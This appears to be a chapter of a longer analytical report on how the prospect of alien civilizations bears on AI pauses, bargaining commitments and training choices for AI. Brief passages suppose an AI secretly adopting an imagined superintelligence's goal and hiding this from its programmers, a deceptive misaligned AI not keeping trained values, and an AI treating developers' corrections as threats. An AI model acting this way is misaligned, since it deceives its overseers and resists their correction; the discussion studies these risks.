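The philosopher Toby Ord has roughly estimated how much a civilization with competitors loses by delaying its expansion. Suppose two civilizations start D light-years apart, both expand at a fraction f of lightspeed, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If they start at the same time, their frontiers meet D/2 light-years from each home. If Earth starts t years late, the alien frontier has already covered ft light-years. The two split the remaining distance, so Earth's frontier reaches only (D − ft)/2 light-years from home.

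Earth's reach has shrunk by the fraction ft/D. If there are similar neighbours on every side, the volume it holds scales with the cube of its reach, so it loses about 3ft/D of that volume, or 3f/D for each year of delay. With D at a billion and f near 1, the yearly loss is about 1 part in 300 million, some 15 times the loss from the expansion of space alone. Ord described the estimate as off the cuff, but the geometry is simple and the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by much.

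| Delay | Share lost if D is 1 billion light-years | Share lost if D is 3 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 9 million |
| One year | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Ten years | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

People have proposed pausing AI development to make it safer, which would presumably also delay expansion. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent, a bad outcome is worth nothing, and the value of a good one is proportional to the territory held. A ten-year pause then makes up for the lost territory if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 50.0000015 percent. If the AI's makers have diminishing returns to territory, an even smaller increase would be enough.

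In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a much shorter delay, to the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company said the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even if this held up all expansion from Earth by six weeks, raising the chance of a good outcome by about 1 in 6 billion would make up for it. The true delay to expansion is probably shorter, since other companies kept working.

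The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies a forecasting model to this proposal and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. A four-month delay would lose about 1 part in a billion.

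Even a small fractional loss from delay is enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom once calculated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives. But the size of the future also multiplies the gain from making a good outcome likelier, so it cancels out of the comparison. The loss also looks modest when measured in galaxies. For territories of the sizes that the grabby aliens model predicts, a ten-year pause would lose between about 0.007 and 0.3 of a galaxy.

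The neighbours would have to be very close to change the answer. With the same 50 percent chance of a good outcome, a ten-year pause would need to improve that chance by a full percentage point to be worthwhile only if D were as small as about 1,500 light-years. For the six-week delay, D would have to be about 17 light-years. For D to be that small, another civilization would have to be setting out from our own part of the Milky Way at almost the same time as us.

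If the aliens have a long head start, D should be the gap that remains when Earth begins to expand, which could be much smaller than the distance between the homes. In the simulation by Hanson and colleagues described earlier, 1 percent of meetings came within 19 million years. If ours were one of those, a ten-year pause would lose about 1 part in 1.3 million.

### Speeding up AI as insurance

The economist Wim Naudé, by contrast, argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be a superintelligent AI and a mortal danger. Because holding AI back could get us killed later, he recommends developing our own faster and keeping the economy growing, so that we have the means to defend ourselves and to spread.

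One of Naudé's reasons comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations hide because any other might destroy them. They can't be sure of a stranger's intentions, and a weak stranger may suddenly become strong. Naudé illustrates this with a game in which Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and an alien that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. The alien gains by striking, because this removes a possible future enemy, and gains nothing by replying or ignoring the broadcast. It therefore strikes, so Earth should stay silent.

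The result follows from those payoffs, since the alien loses nothing by striking and has nothing to gain from trade. The answer might change if striking could reveal the alien's position to others, as Naudé points out, or if the victim could strike back. He also concedes that AIs might not see each other as threats the way evolved creatures do.

His other reason is that resources are limited, so civilizations have to expand or lose out to those that do. If settled galaxies are hard to take, this is a sound argument for expanding at some point, but not for starting a few years sooner, which wouldn't matter by Ord's estimate.

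A stronger version of the insurance argument concerns the danger we are in before we expand. Everything we value is on one planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin grants that a civilization with a galaxy's resources could probably destroy Earth with a well-aimed laser. He thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, since none has happened in the past billion years.

As with the empty sky, a selection effect weakens this evidence, because only survivors can observe it. Still, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a million per year, a thousand times what the record suggests. Ten fewer years of exposure would then lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000. But a misaligned AI might defend the solar system very well without protecting us, so building AI ten years sooner would make us safer only if the hurry raised the risk of the AI going wrong by less than 1 in 100,000.

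Naudé argues that humanity may eventually face extinction by alien AI if it never builds its own, and that building one would give it at least a small chance of survival. This is a reason to build advanced AI eventually, and it leaves plenty of time to build it carefully.

### Delays that never end

Bostrom also thinks that a permanent failure to build superintelligence would be much worse than a late start. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* he asks what timing the host might prefer, as distinct from what he thinks would be best overall. A delay of a century hardly matters in itself, because it is negligible on an astronomical scale. Delay matters more if the host cares about those alive today, since about 60 million people die each year. He adds that the number of digital minds may be doubling yearly, so a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the total time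 such minds had lived by then.

His main worry is that a pause could become permanent, either because a catastrophe happens in the meantime or because the restrictions never end. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead works out how to build superintelligence and stops to check its safety measures. Its competitors will catch up eventually, which limits how long the pause can last. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a worldwide ban on running advanced AI models. During those six months, opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may grow stronger.

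This danger can easily outweigh everything aliens might take. Suppose a ten-year pause has a 1 percent chance of never ending, and the chance of a good outcome without the pause is 50 percent. To be worthwhile, the pause must then raise the chance of a good outcome, if AI is built, by about half a percentage point. That is more than 300,000 times the gain needed to make up for the lost territory. Half a point may be easy to achieve if AI is as dangerous as many researchers believe, but it is still a significant requirement, and the gain required depends far more on the pause's form than on its length.

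Anthropic's delay resembles the self-limiting kind, since the company chose it, set a rough end date and has rivals only months behind. It may also be too short to achieve much. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is much longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. Such an agreement is closer to the pause that Bostrom fears, though its designers could reduce the danger by fixing in advance how it would end.

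Bostrom does not know whether a later superintelligence would have a better character. More time might let researchers solve alignment, but computing power would also accumulate, so progress could be more explosive once it resumed.

### Reflection before settlement

Ord and others would like humanity to spend a long time working out its values before it settles other stars. Waiting would lose little territory to the aliens. If D is a billion light-years, humanity could reflect for more than three million years before losing 1 percent of the territory.

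In *What Is At Stake?*, Robin Hanson argues that if grabby civilizations will fill the universe anyway, our choices affect our descendants' lives until contact, but after that they affect only how much we influence a mixture of many civilizations. We should therefore aim to become worth imitating. If he is right, having something to offer at contact may matter as much as holding more galaxies.

Sandberg has a more practical reason to settle some questions before expanding. Once settlers are far apart, nobody can enforce rules among them, so bad rules or none at all could lead to enormous waste. The same resources could support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation if saved until the universe is much colder, but settlers who feared their neighbours might use them up long before then.

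The pressure to leave early comes mostly from other people on Earth. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. The weaker group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret while everyone else is still reflecting. A long reflection would need an agreement not to launch and a way to check that everyone kept it.

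### Whether haste could start a fight

Naudé's advice to hurry is in tension with a warning he quotes from Seth Baum and colleagues. They wrote in 2011 that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, because aliens who thought it was one might strike first. The warning could matter if there were aliens within a few thousand light-years. Aliens a billion light-years away would not see our expansion until it was well on its way to them, and they could not tell whether it had started ten years earlier or later.

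How the AI expands is more likely to provoke a conflict than when it starts. If it followed Sandberg's advice to concentrate on middle distances, it would skip nearer galaxies to claim contested ones. If an alien civilization did the same, the two would have scattered holdings in each other's path instead of a single border, and so more places to quarrel over.

A race to expand could also use up the resources it was meant to win. Sandberg points out that once both sides have reached the speed limit set by dust, they can gain only by gambling, for example by sending probes that will probably fail in the hope that one gets through first. A civilization could use almost unlimited resources this way.

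It also isn't always clear who came first. Suppose the AI from Earth and an alien reach opposite edges of a cluster 10 million light-years wide, and one arrives a million years before the other. No signal could have crossed the cluster in that time, so each would have settled its edge believing the cluster was empty. According to relativity, even the order of the two arrivals depends on the observer's motion, unless both sides adopt the same standard clock. If the AI had started earlier, it would have had the same dispute over a different cluster.

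The AI could avoid some of these conflicts by expanding outwards from home without leaping ahead, and by claiming only the galaxies it had settled. It would lose some distant galaxies that a more aggressive AI might have won, but the alien could more easily see where the AI's territory ended.

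## What to build in now and what to leave to later AI

A ten-year delay would barely change how much territory an AI from Earth holds at contact, so there seems to be plenty of time to decide how it should bargain. Contact is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and for a long time after launch Earth could still send its outposts a better policy.

A superintelligence that shared our goals would also choose that policy better than we can. It would correct our mistakes, and it would probably reach our correct answers without our help. The commenter on *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* who wanted to leave alien values to a later AI made one exception, for the possibility that we might already live inside an alien civilization's sphere of influence. Otherwise, the case for waiting is strong as long as the AI is aligned and has not already committed itself to something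 foolish.

### Keeping early AIs off the subject

Yudkowsky has defended the stricter view that the first advanced AIs should not think about distant civilizations at all. To predict what an alien superintelligence would do, an AI might have to simulate one in detail, and a hostile mind inside the simulation might manipulate its way out. The AI might also come to believe that it was in an alien's simulation and start doing what it thought the alien wanted.

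An early AI that models distant superintelligences could even be blackmailed by one it had only imagined. For example, it might imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, and conclude that this being will do something terrible unless the AI immediately adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. Simulated aliens might also be conscious, in which case the AI could harm them just by thinking about them. An early AI doesn't need to take these risks, because no task we would give it requires modeling distant superintelligences.

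Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, was not worried about simulated superintelligences. He thought safety researchers should not raise concerns that sound crazy unless they have very solid grounds, or else nobody will listen to their real concerns. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not lead with this concern. He had in mind a very capable AI that is safe because its goals are limited, but that thinks hard about a hostile mind without such limits.

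A complete ban on AIs thinking about aliens would be difficult to enforce, because any curious reasoner might ask why the sky looks empty. It is also too late, since language models already discuss aliens readily. Developers could still discourage AIs from working out in detail what a particular superintelligence would demand of them. They could do this and still give an AI simple bargaining traits, because an AI can learn to ignore imaginary blackmailers without studying any.

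Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, also suggests it might be good to keep early AIs away from such topics until they and we are more competent. One of his reasons is that an agent can learn too much too early, because every decision theory formalised so far can leave an agent worse off for having learned something.

### Agreements that have to come before knowledge

Suppose two civilizations will reach a cluster of 100 galaxies, each has an even chance of being the stronger, and each values x galaxies at √x. If the stronger one takes everything, each has an expected value of 5. If they split the cluster equally, each gets √50, or about 7.1. While neither knows which is stronger, both would do well to bind themselves to share with anyone who has done the same. But once the AI from Earth learns that it is the stronger, it can get 10 by taking everything, so it no longer wants the agreement.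 If it surveys its neighbours before deciding whether to bind itself, it may therefore be too late to make the agreement.

This is a good reason to settle the terms before contact, but a weak reason for us to settle them today, because the AI could bind itself at any time before it learned how strong it was. If it followed updateless decision theory, it could even bind itself afterwards, since it would still choose the plan that looked best beforehand. The early priority is to make the AI able to reason this way.

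Committing early is also risky, because an agent may bind itself before it has thought of everything that matters. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having conceived of it. For example, an AI might never have imagined an idea of fairness that aliens hold.

They illustrate the problem with a game of Chicken in which the other driver can perfectly predict what Alice will do. If she would go straight no matter what, a normal driver foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing him go straight, he goes straight and she loses 1. If they crash, she loses 10. She therefore commits to going straight, without considering that some drivers go straight whatever she does. If she then sees the other driver going straight, keeping her commitment means losing 10 instead of 1.

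A *closed-minded* Alice sticks to her plan and crashes. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability, p, she should have given to stubborn drivers at the start, had she thought of them. Always going straight would have lost her 10p on average, and being ready to swerve would have lost her 1, so she swerves if p is above 10 percent. Her decision depends on p, not on how likely this particular driver is to be stubborn. If p should have been 5 percent, she goes straight even though she can see the crash coming, because going straight was still the better policy on average.

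Normal drivers can exploit her open-mindedness. One of them can go straight on purpose so that she thinks of stubborn drivers and gives way. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best one by her revised starting beliefs and immune to this trick. They prefer the policy that is best by those beliefs and accept some exploitation.

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that making a commitment revocable always reduces its value. The reply was that Alice loses nothing on average, judged by the beliefs she should have started with. A more serious criticism is that agents could race to surprise each other, each doing something unheard-of to make the others revise their plans. This would be another form of commitment race, and a particular danger with aliens, because almost anything they did might be new to us.

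The danger depends on how the AI assigns probabilities to possibilities it has just thought of. If it gave every new possibility the same weight as the old ones, p would jump to 50 percent, and any alien could make it give way by raising a new possibility. It would be harder to manipulate if it first estimated how often evolution is likely to produce stubborn civilizations. Macé and colleagues leave open which method is right.

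They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might close its mind. For example, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That could be an advantage between strangers who can barely read each other's code. But an AI can close its mind later and may be unable to reopen it, so an AI built now should stay open to possibilities that nobody has yet considered.

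### If the AI does not share our goals

Leaving everything to a later AI works only if that AI wants what we want. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché argues that the existence of aliens makes it more important to prepare for the possibility that the AI will want something else.

His argument rests on two hypotheses. One is that other civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources we could reach, whether or not anything from Earth did. The other is that those civilizations would, on average, do about as much good with each galaxy as ours would. If both are true, it matters less whether Earth sends anything into space and more what it sends.

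*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* tests the first hypothesis using existing models of how common civilizations are. Riché's best guess, based on Cook's model, is that others would take 84 percent of what we would have held. A more conservative estimate, based on an older model by Finnveden, is 64 percent. Both figures assume that every exact copy of us elsewhere in a very large universe makes the same choice we do. Crowded universes contain many more such copies than nearly empty ones, so they count for more in the decision. Without that assumption, the cases in which we are alone and nobody would replace us matter most, and Riché finds the hypothesis mostly incorrect.

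The evidence for the second hypothesis is thinner. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that evolution and a series of nearly winner-takes-all races narrow the range of beings who get to shape a spacefaring civilization. Riché guesses that aliens would produce 95 to 99 percent as much value as we would from the same resources, mostly because we know too little to predict a difference. He uses 90 percent to be cautious. Multiplying this by 84 percent gives about 75 percent, so if nothing from Earth ever expanded, only about a quarter of the expected long-run value would be lost. (This leaves out the people alive today, who would have every reason to mind.)

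*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* concludes that, in Riché's optimistic scenario, keeping a misaligned AI on Earth would be worth about half as much as replacing it with an aligned one. In this scenario, we have an even chance of aligning our AI, and half of misaligned AIs would expand into space. (The other half might, for example, destroy humanity and then be unable to survive without it.) Two-thirds of the AIs that could expand from Earth are then aligned. If an aligned AI's expansion is worth 1 and a misaligned AI's is worth 0, and aliens succeed as often as we do, the territory we leave to them is worth about 75 percent of two-thirds, or 0.5.

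Riché uses "Plan B" to mean work on scenarios where alignment fails. His main example is training early AIs to be averse to colonizing space. Developers could remove the aversion if they later built an AI that was aligned and accepted correction. For misaligned AIs, instilling this aversion is the opposite of having them expand early, and if it worked, there would be no encounter with aliens to prepare for.

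### Doubts about Plan B

The value of leaving space to aliens depends heavily on whether they exist. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Toby Ord, who thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. The value also depends on how well aliens align their own AIs. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, we have a 1 percent chance of success and aliens do no better, so the territory left to them is worth only about 0.015. Plan B is most attractive if you think humans are unusually bad at aligning AI.

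A deeper objection is that we shouldn't be satisfied with alien values just because we don't know how they differ from ours. One critic pointed out that he has some influence over what humans do with the future and none over what aliens do. The best futures may also be far better than middling ones. Finnveden, in calculations described below, guesses that what a typical alien civilization wants is worth about 18 percent as much to him as what he wants. Using that figure instead of 90 percent lowers the value of the territory left to aliens in the optimistic scenario from 0.5 to about 0.1.

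The aversion could also remain in an AI that turned out to be aligned. In the optimistic scenario, perfectly effective training would stop the 25 percent of cases in which a misaligned AI expands. If the territory left to aliens is worth 0.5, this benefit outweighs the harm as long as the chance that the aversion can't be removed from an aligned AI is below 50 percent. If that territory is worth 0.1, the chance has to be below about 6 percent, which would be difficult to achieve because developers would be trying to make the aversion hard to remove.

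Another critic asked whether releasing a misaligned AI was much the same as letting an alien civilization take over. Riché replied that the two are very different because, as far as we can tell, an alien civilization has about the same chance as ours of doing well, whereas a misaligned AI has already failed and would take space from aliens who might have succeeded. This is right as long as aliens align their AIs reasonably often.

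Developers have gentler ways to influence a misaligned AI. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* (2022) suggests that coarse changes to training could make an AI less spiteful or less fond of risk, even if its goals turned out wrong in other ways. If developers train several AIs together and keep whichever scores highest, each AI benefits from lowering the others' scores and may come to value harming others, whatever else it values. Developers can remove that incentive without predicting the AI's goals by rewarding each AI only for its own results. They would have to do this early, before the AI learned to behave well merely because training rewarded it.

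### Cooperating with civilizations we will never meet

If the aliens only ever met a misaligned AI, they would benefit from its good behaviour, but we might not. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an argument for caring about those aliens anyway. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017, and *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains it with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Your copy will choose whatever you choose, so you do better by cooperating, even though neither of you can affect the other. Agents who merely think like you are less likely to make the same choice, but a large enough universe contains a great many of them.

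Sharing can benefit your values more than taking does, even if the agents you help aren't the ones who help you. Suppose there are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and divide it evenly among everyone's values. Your choice is weak evidence about theirs. Given your choice, an agent who shares your values is 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and any other agent is 0.1 points more likely. If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, they gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values.

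Because there are so many agents, whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much weaker this evidence is for agents with different values, and hardly at all on its absolute strength. In this example it is half as strong for those agents, and sharing stops being worthwhile once it is only about a third as strong. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes the true ratio as highly contested. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory will reject the whole argument, since none of these agents can affect each other.

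Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, applies this to misaligned AI. Let f be the average overlap between our values and those of another civilization, and let r be how strongly our choices correlate with civilizations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. ECL then multiplies the importance of helping a random civilization by

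1 + r(1 − f)/f.

Finnveden guesses there is a one-third chance that his values are simple, in which case a third of evolved civilizations might share them. Otherwise his values are complex, and he would care about benefits to other civilizations about 10 percent as much as benefits to his own. Averaging the two cases gives an f of about 18 percent. He puts r at about a third, which makes the multiplier about 2.5. A benefit to a random alien civilization would then be worth about 45 percent as much to us as the same benefit to our own values, instead of 18 percent. He calls these guesses wild and settles on a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier.

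With the same guess for r, the million-agent example would fall almost exactly at the point where sharing stops being worthwhile. A reader also pointed out that one of the articles cited in support of r argues only that we correlate with agents who are not exact copies of us. Those agents might still share our values, in which case we would have no extra reason to help anyone else.

Finnveden thinks the argument works better for evolved aliens than for distant misaligned AIs, because evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face more similar decisions, such as how to build a first superintelligence. If we make ours treat other civilizations decently, that is some evidence that others do the same. We don't need to know much about what those civilizations want. An earlier draft of *Implications of ECL* suggests that aliens would probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative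 neighbours to quarrelsome ones. The draft adds that ECL might discourage hasty commitments, which put everyone at risk for the chance of a better position.

An AI's makers can act on this argument without building an AI that reasons the same way, which is good because evidential agents are easier to blackmail.

### Would a trait last?

Whatever we train into an AI today would have to survive every later redesign, including those the AI carried out itself. Suppose each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving a trait. The trait then has a 37 percent chance of lasting through 100 redesigns and almost no chance of lasting through 1,000. For an even chance of lasting through 1,000, each redesign would need about a 99.93 percent chance of preserving it. An AI that learned to copy its goals exactly could stop this decay, but the trait would have to survive until then.

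Goals are more likely to last than bargaining rules. An AI has a reason to give its successors the same goals, since successors with different goals would work towards something else. But it would replace a rule about responding to threats as soon as it found one that served its goals better. A lack of spite, or a tendency to value each additional piece of territory less, might therefore outlast a policy of refusing threats. If the AI is aligned, replacing a rule does little harm, because the AI will presumably choose a better one.

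Recent experiments with language models give little reason to expect traits to last. In the March 2026 tests of cosmic norms, a constitution included in the prompt changed one Claude model's priorities but had much less effect on its successor. Because the constitution was only prompted, the result does not show that trained values disappear.

In the April 2026 experiment with surrogate goals, the trained response carried over to unfamiliar scenarios. But the experiment involved only one round of training, so it did not test whether the response would survive another. Riché conceded in 2025 that a misaligned AI, particularly a deceptive one, might not fully learn or preserve the values its developers tried to give it.

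Knowledge may survive redesign better than trained traits do. After a thousand redesigns, an aligned AI could still read a good analysis of surrogate goals, even if no earlier version had been trained to have such a goal. A misaligned AI could also read the analysis and would use whatever served its own goals.

### What the possibility of aliens adds

AIs built on Earth may threaten each other within years, which is reason enough to study threats and surrogate goals. To estimate how much aliens add to the value of this research, suppose a piece of work would lower the chance of a disastrous conflict by the same amount on Earth and at a distant border with aliens. A conflict on Earth could lose us the whole future. Suppose a border conflict would lose us a tenth of it, the chance of having neighbours is 50 percent, and the chance that today's work matters so far ahead is 1 percent. Aliens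 then add 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one part in 2,000, to the value of the work.

If we give a loss to the aliens 45 percent of the weight of an equal loss to us, the figure rises to about one part in 1,400. Even if today's work were certain to matter at the border, aliens would add only about 7 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for aliens to be the main reason for such work.

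The prospect of bargaining with aliens could still affect which methods look best. A method that relies on shared inspectors or laws could work on Earth but fail with aliens. When two methods work equally well on Earth, we should prefer the one that requires less trust and less knowledge of the other side.

### Research, install or leave open

Threat-resistance and surrogate goals are worth researching now, but installing either too early could go badly wrong. An AI might mistake its developers' corrections for threats, or protect its surrogate goal at the expense of everything else. Open-minded commitments also need research, particularly on how an AI should assign probabilities to possibilities it has only just thought of. Plan B deserves some study too, but developers shouldn't train an AI to avoid space until they know they can reverse the training.

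A few traits are worth installing now because they help on Earth even if there are no aliens. Developers can avoid rewarding AIs for harming one another. They can also train AIs to look for agreements that benefit both sides, to avoid irrevocable commitments, and not to obey blackmailers they have only imagined. Installing these traits doesn't require a theory of alien minds, and little is lost if later AIs discard them.

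It is harder to decide whether to build in diminishing returns to territory now. They would make a misaligned AI easier to live with, but an aligned AI should have them only if its makers do. The same is true of porous values, which could lead an aligned AI to give up galaxies for something its makers don't want. Both are better suited to research on fallback goals than to an AI that we expect to be aligned.

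We can leave almost every question specific to aliens to later AI. We don't need to decide which division of a cluster is fair, what monument to build at a border, which norms older civilizations might share, or whom to promise half of the universe. We also don't need to decide when to start expanding. An aligned superintelligence would have millions of years to work on these questions, and a misaligned one would probably ignore our answers.
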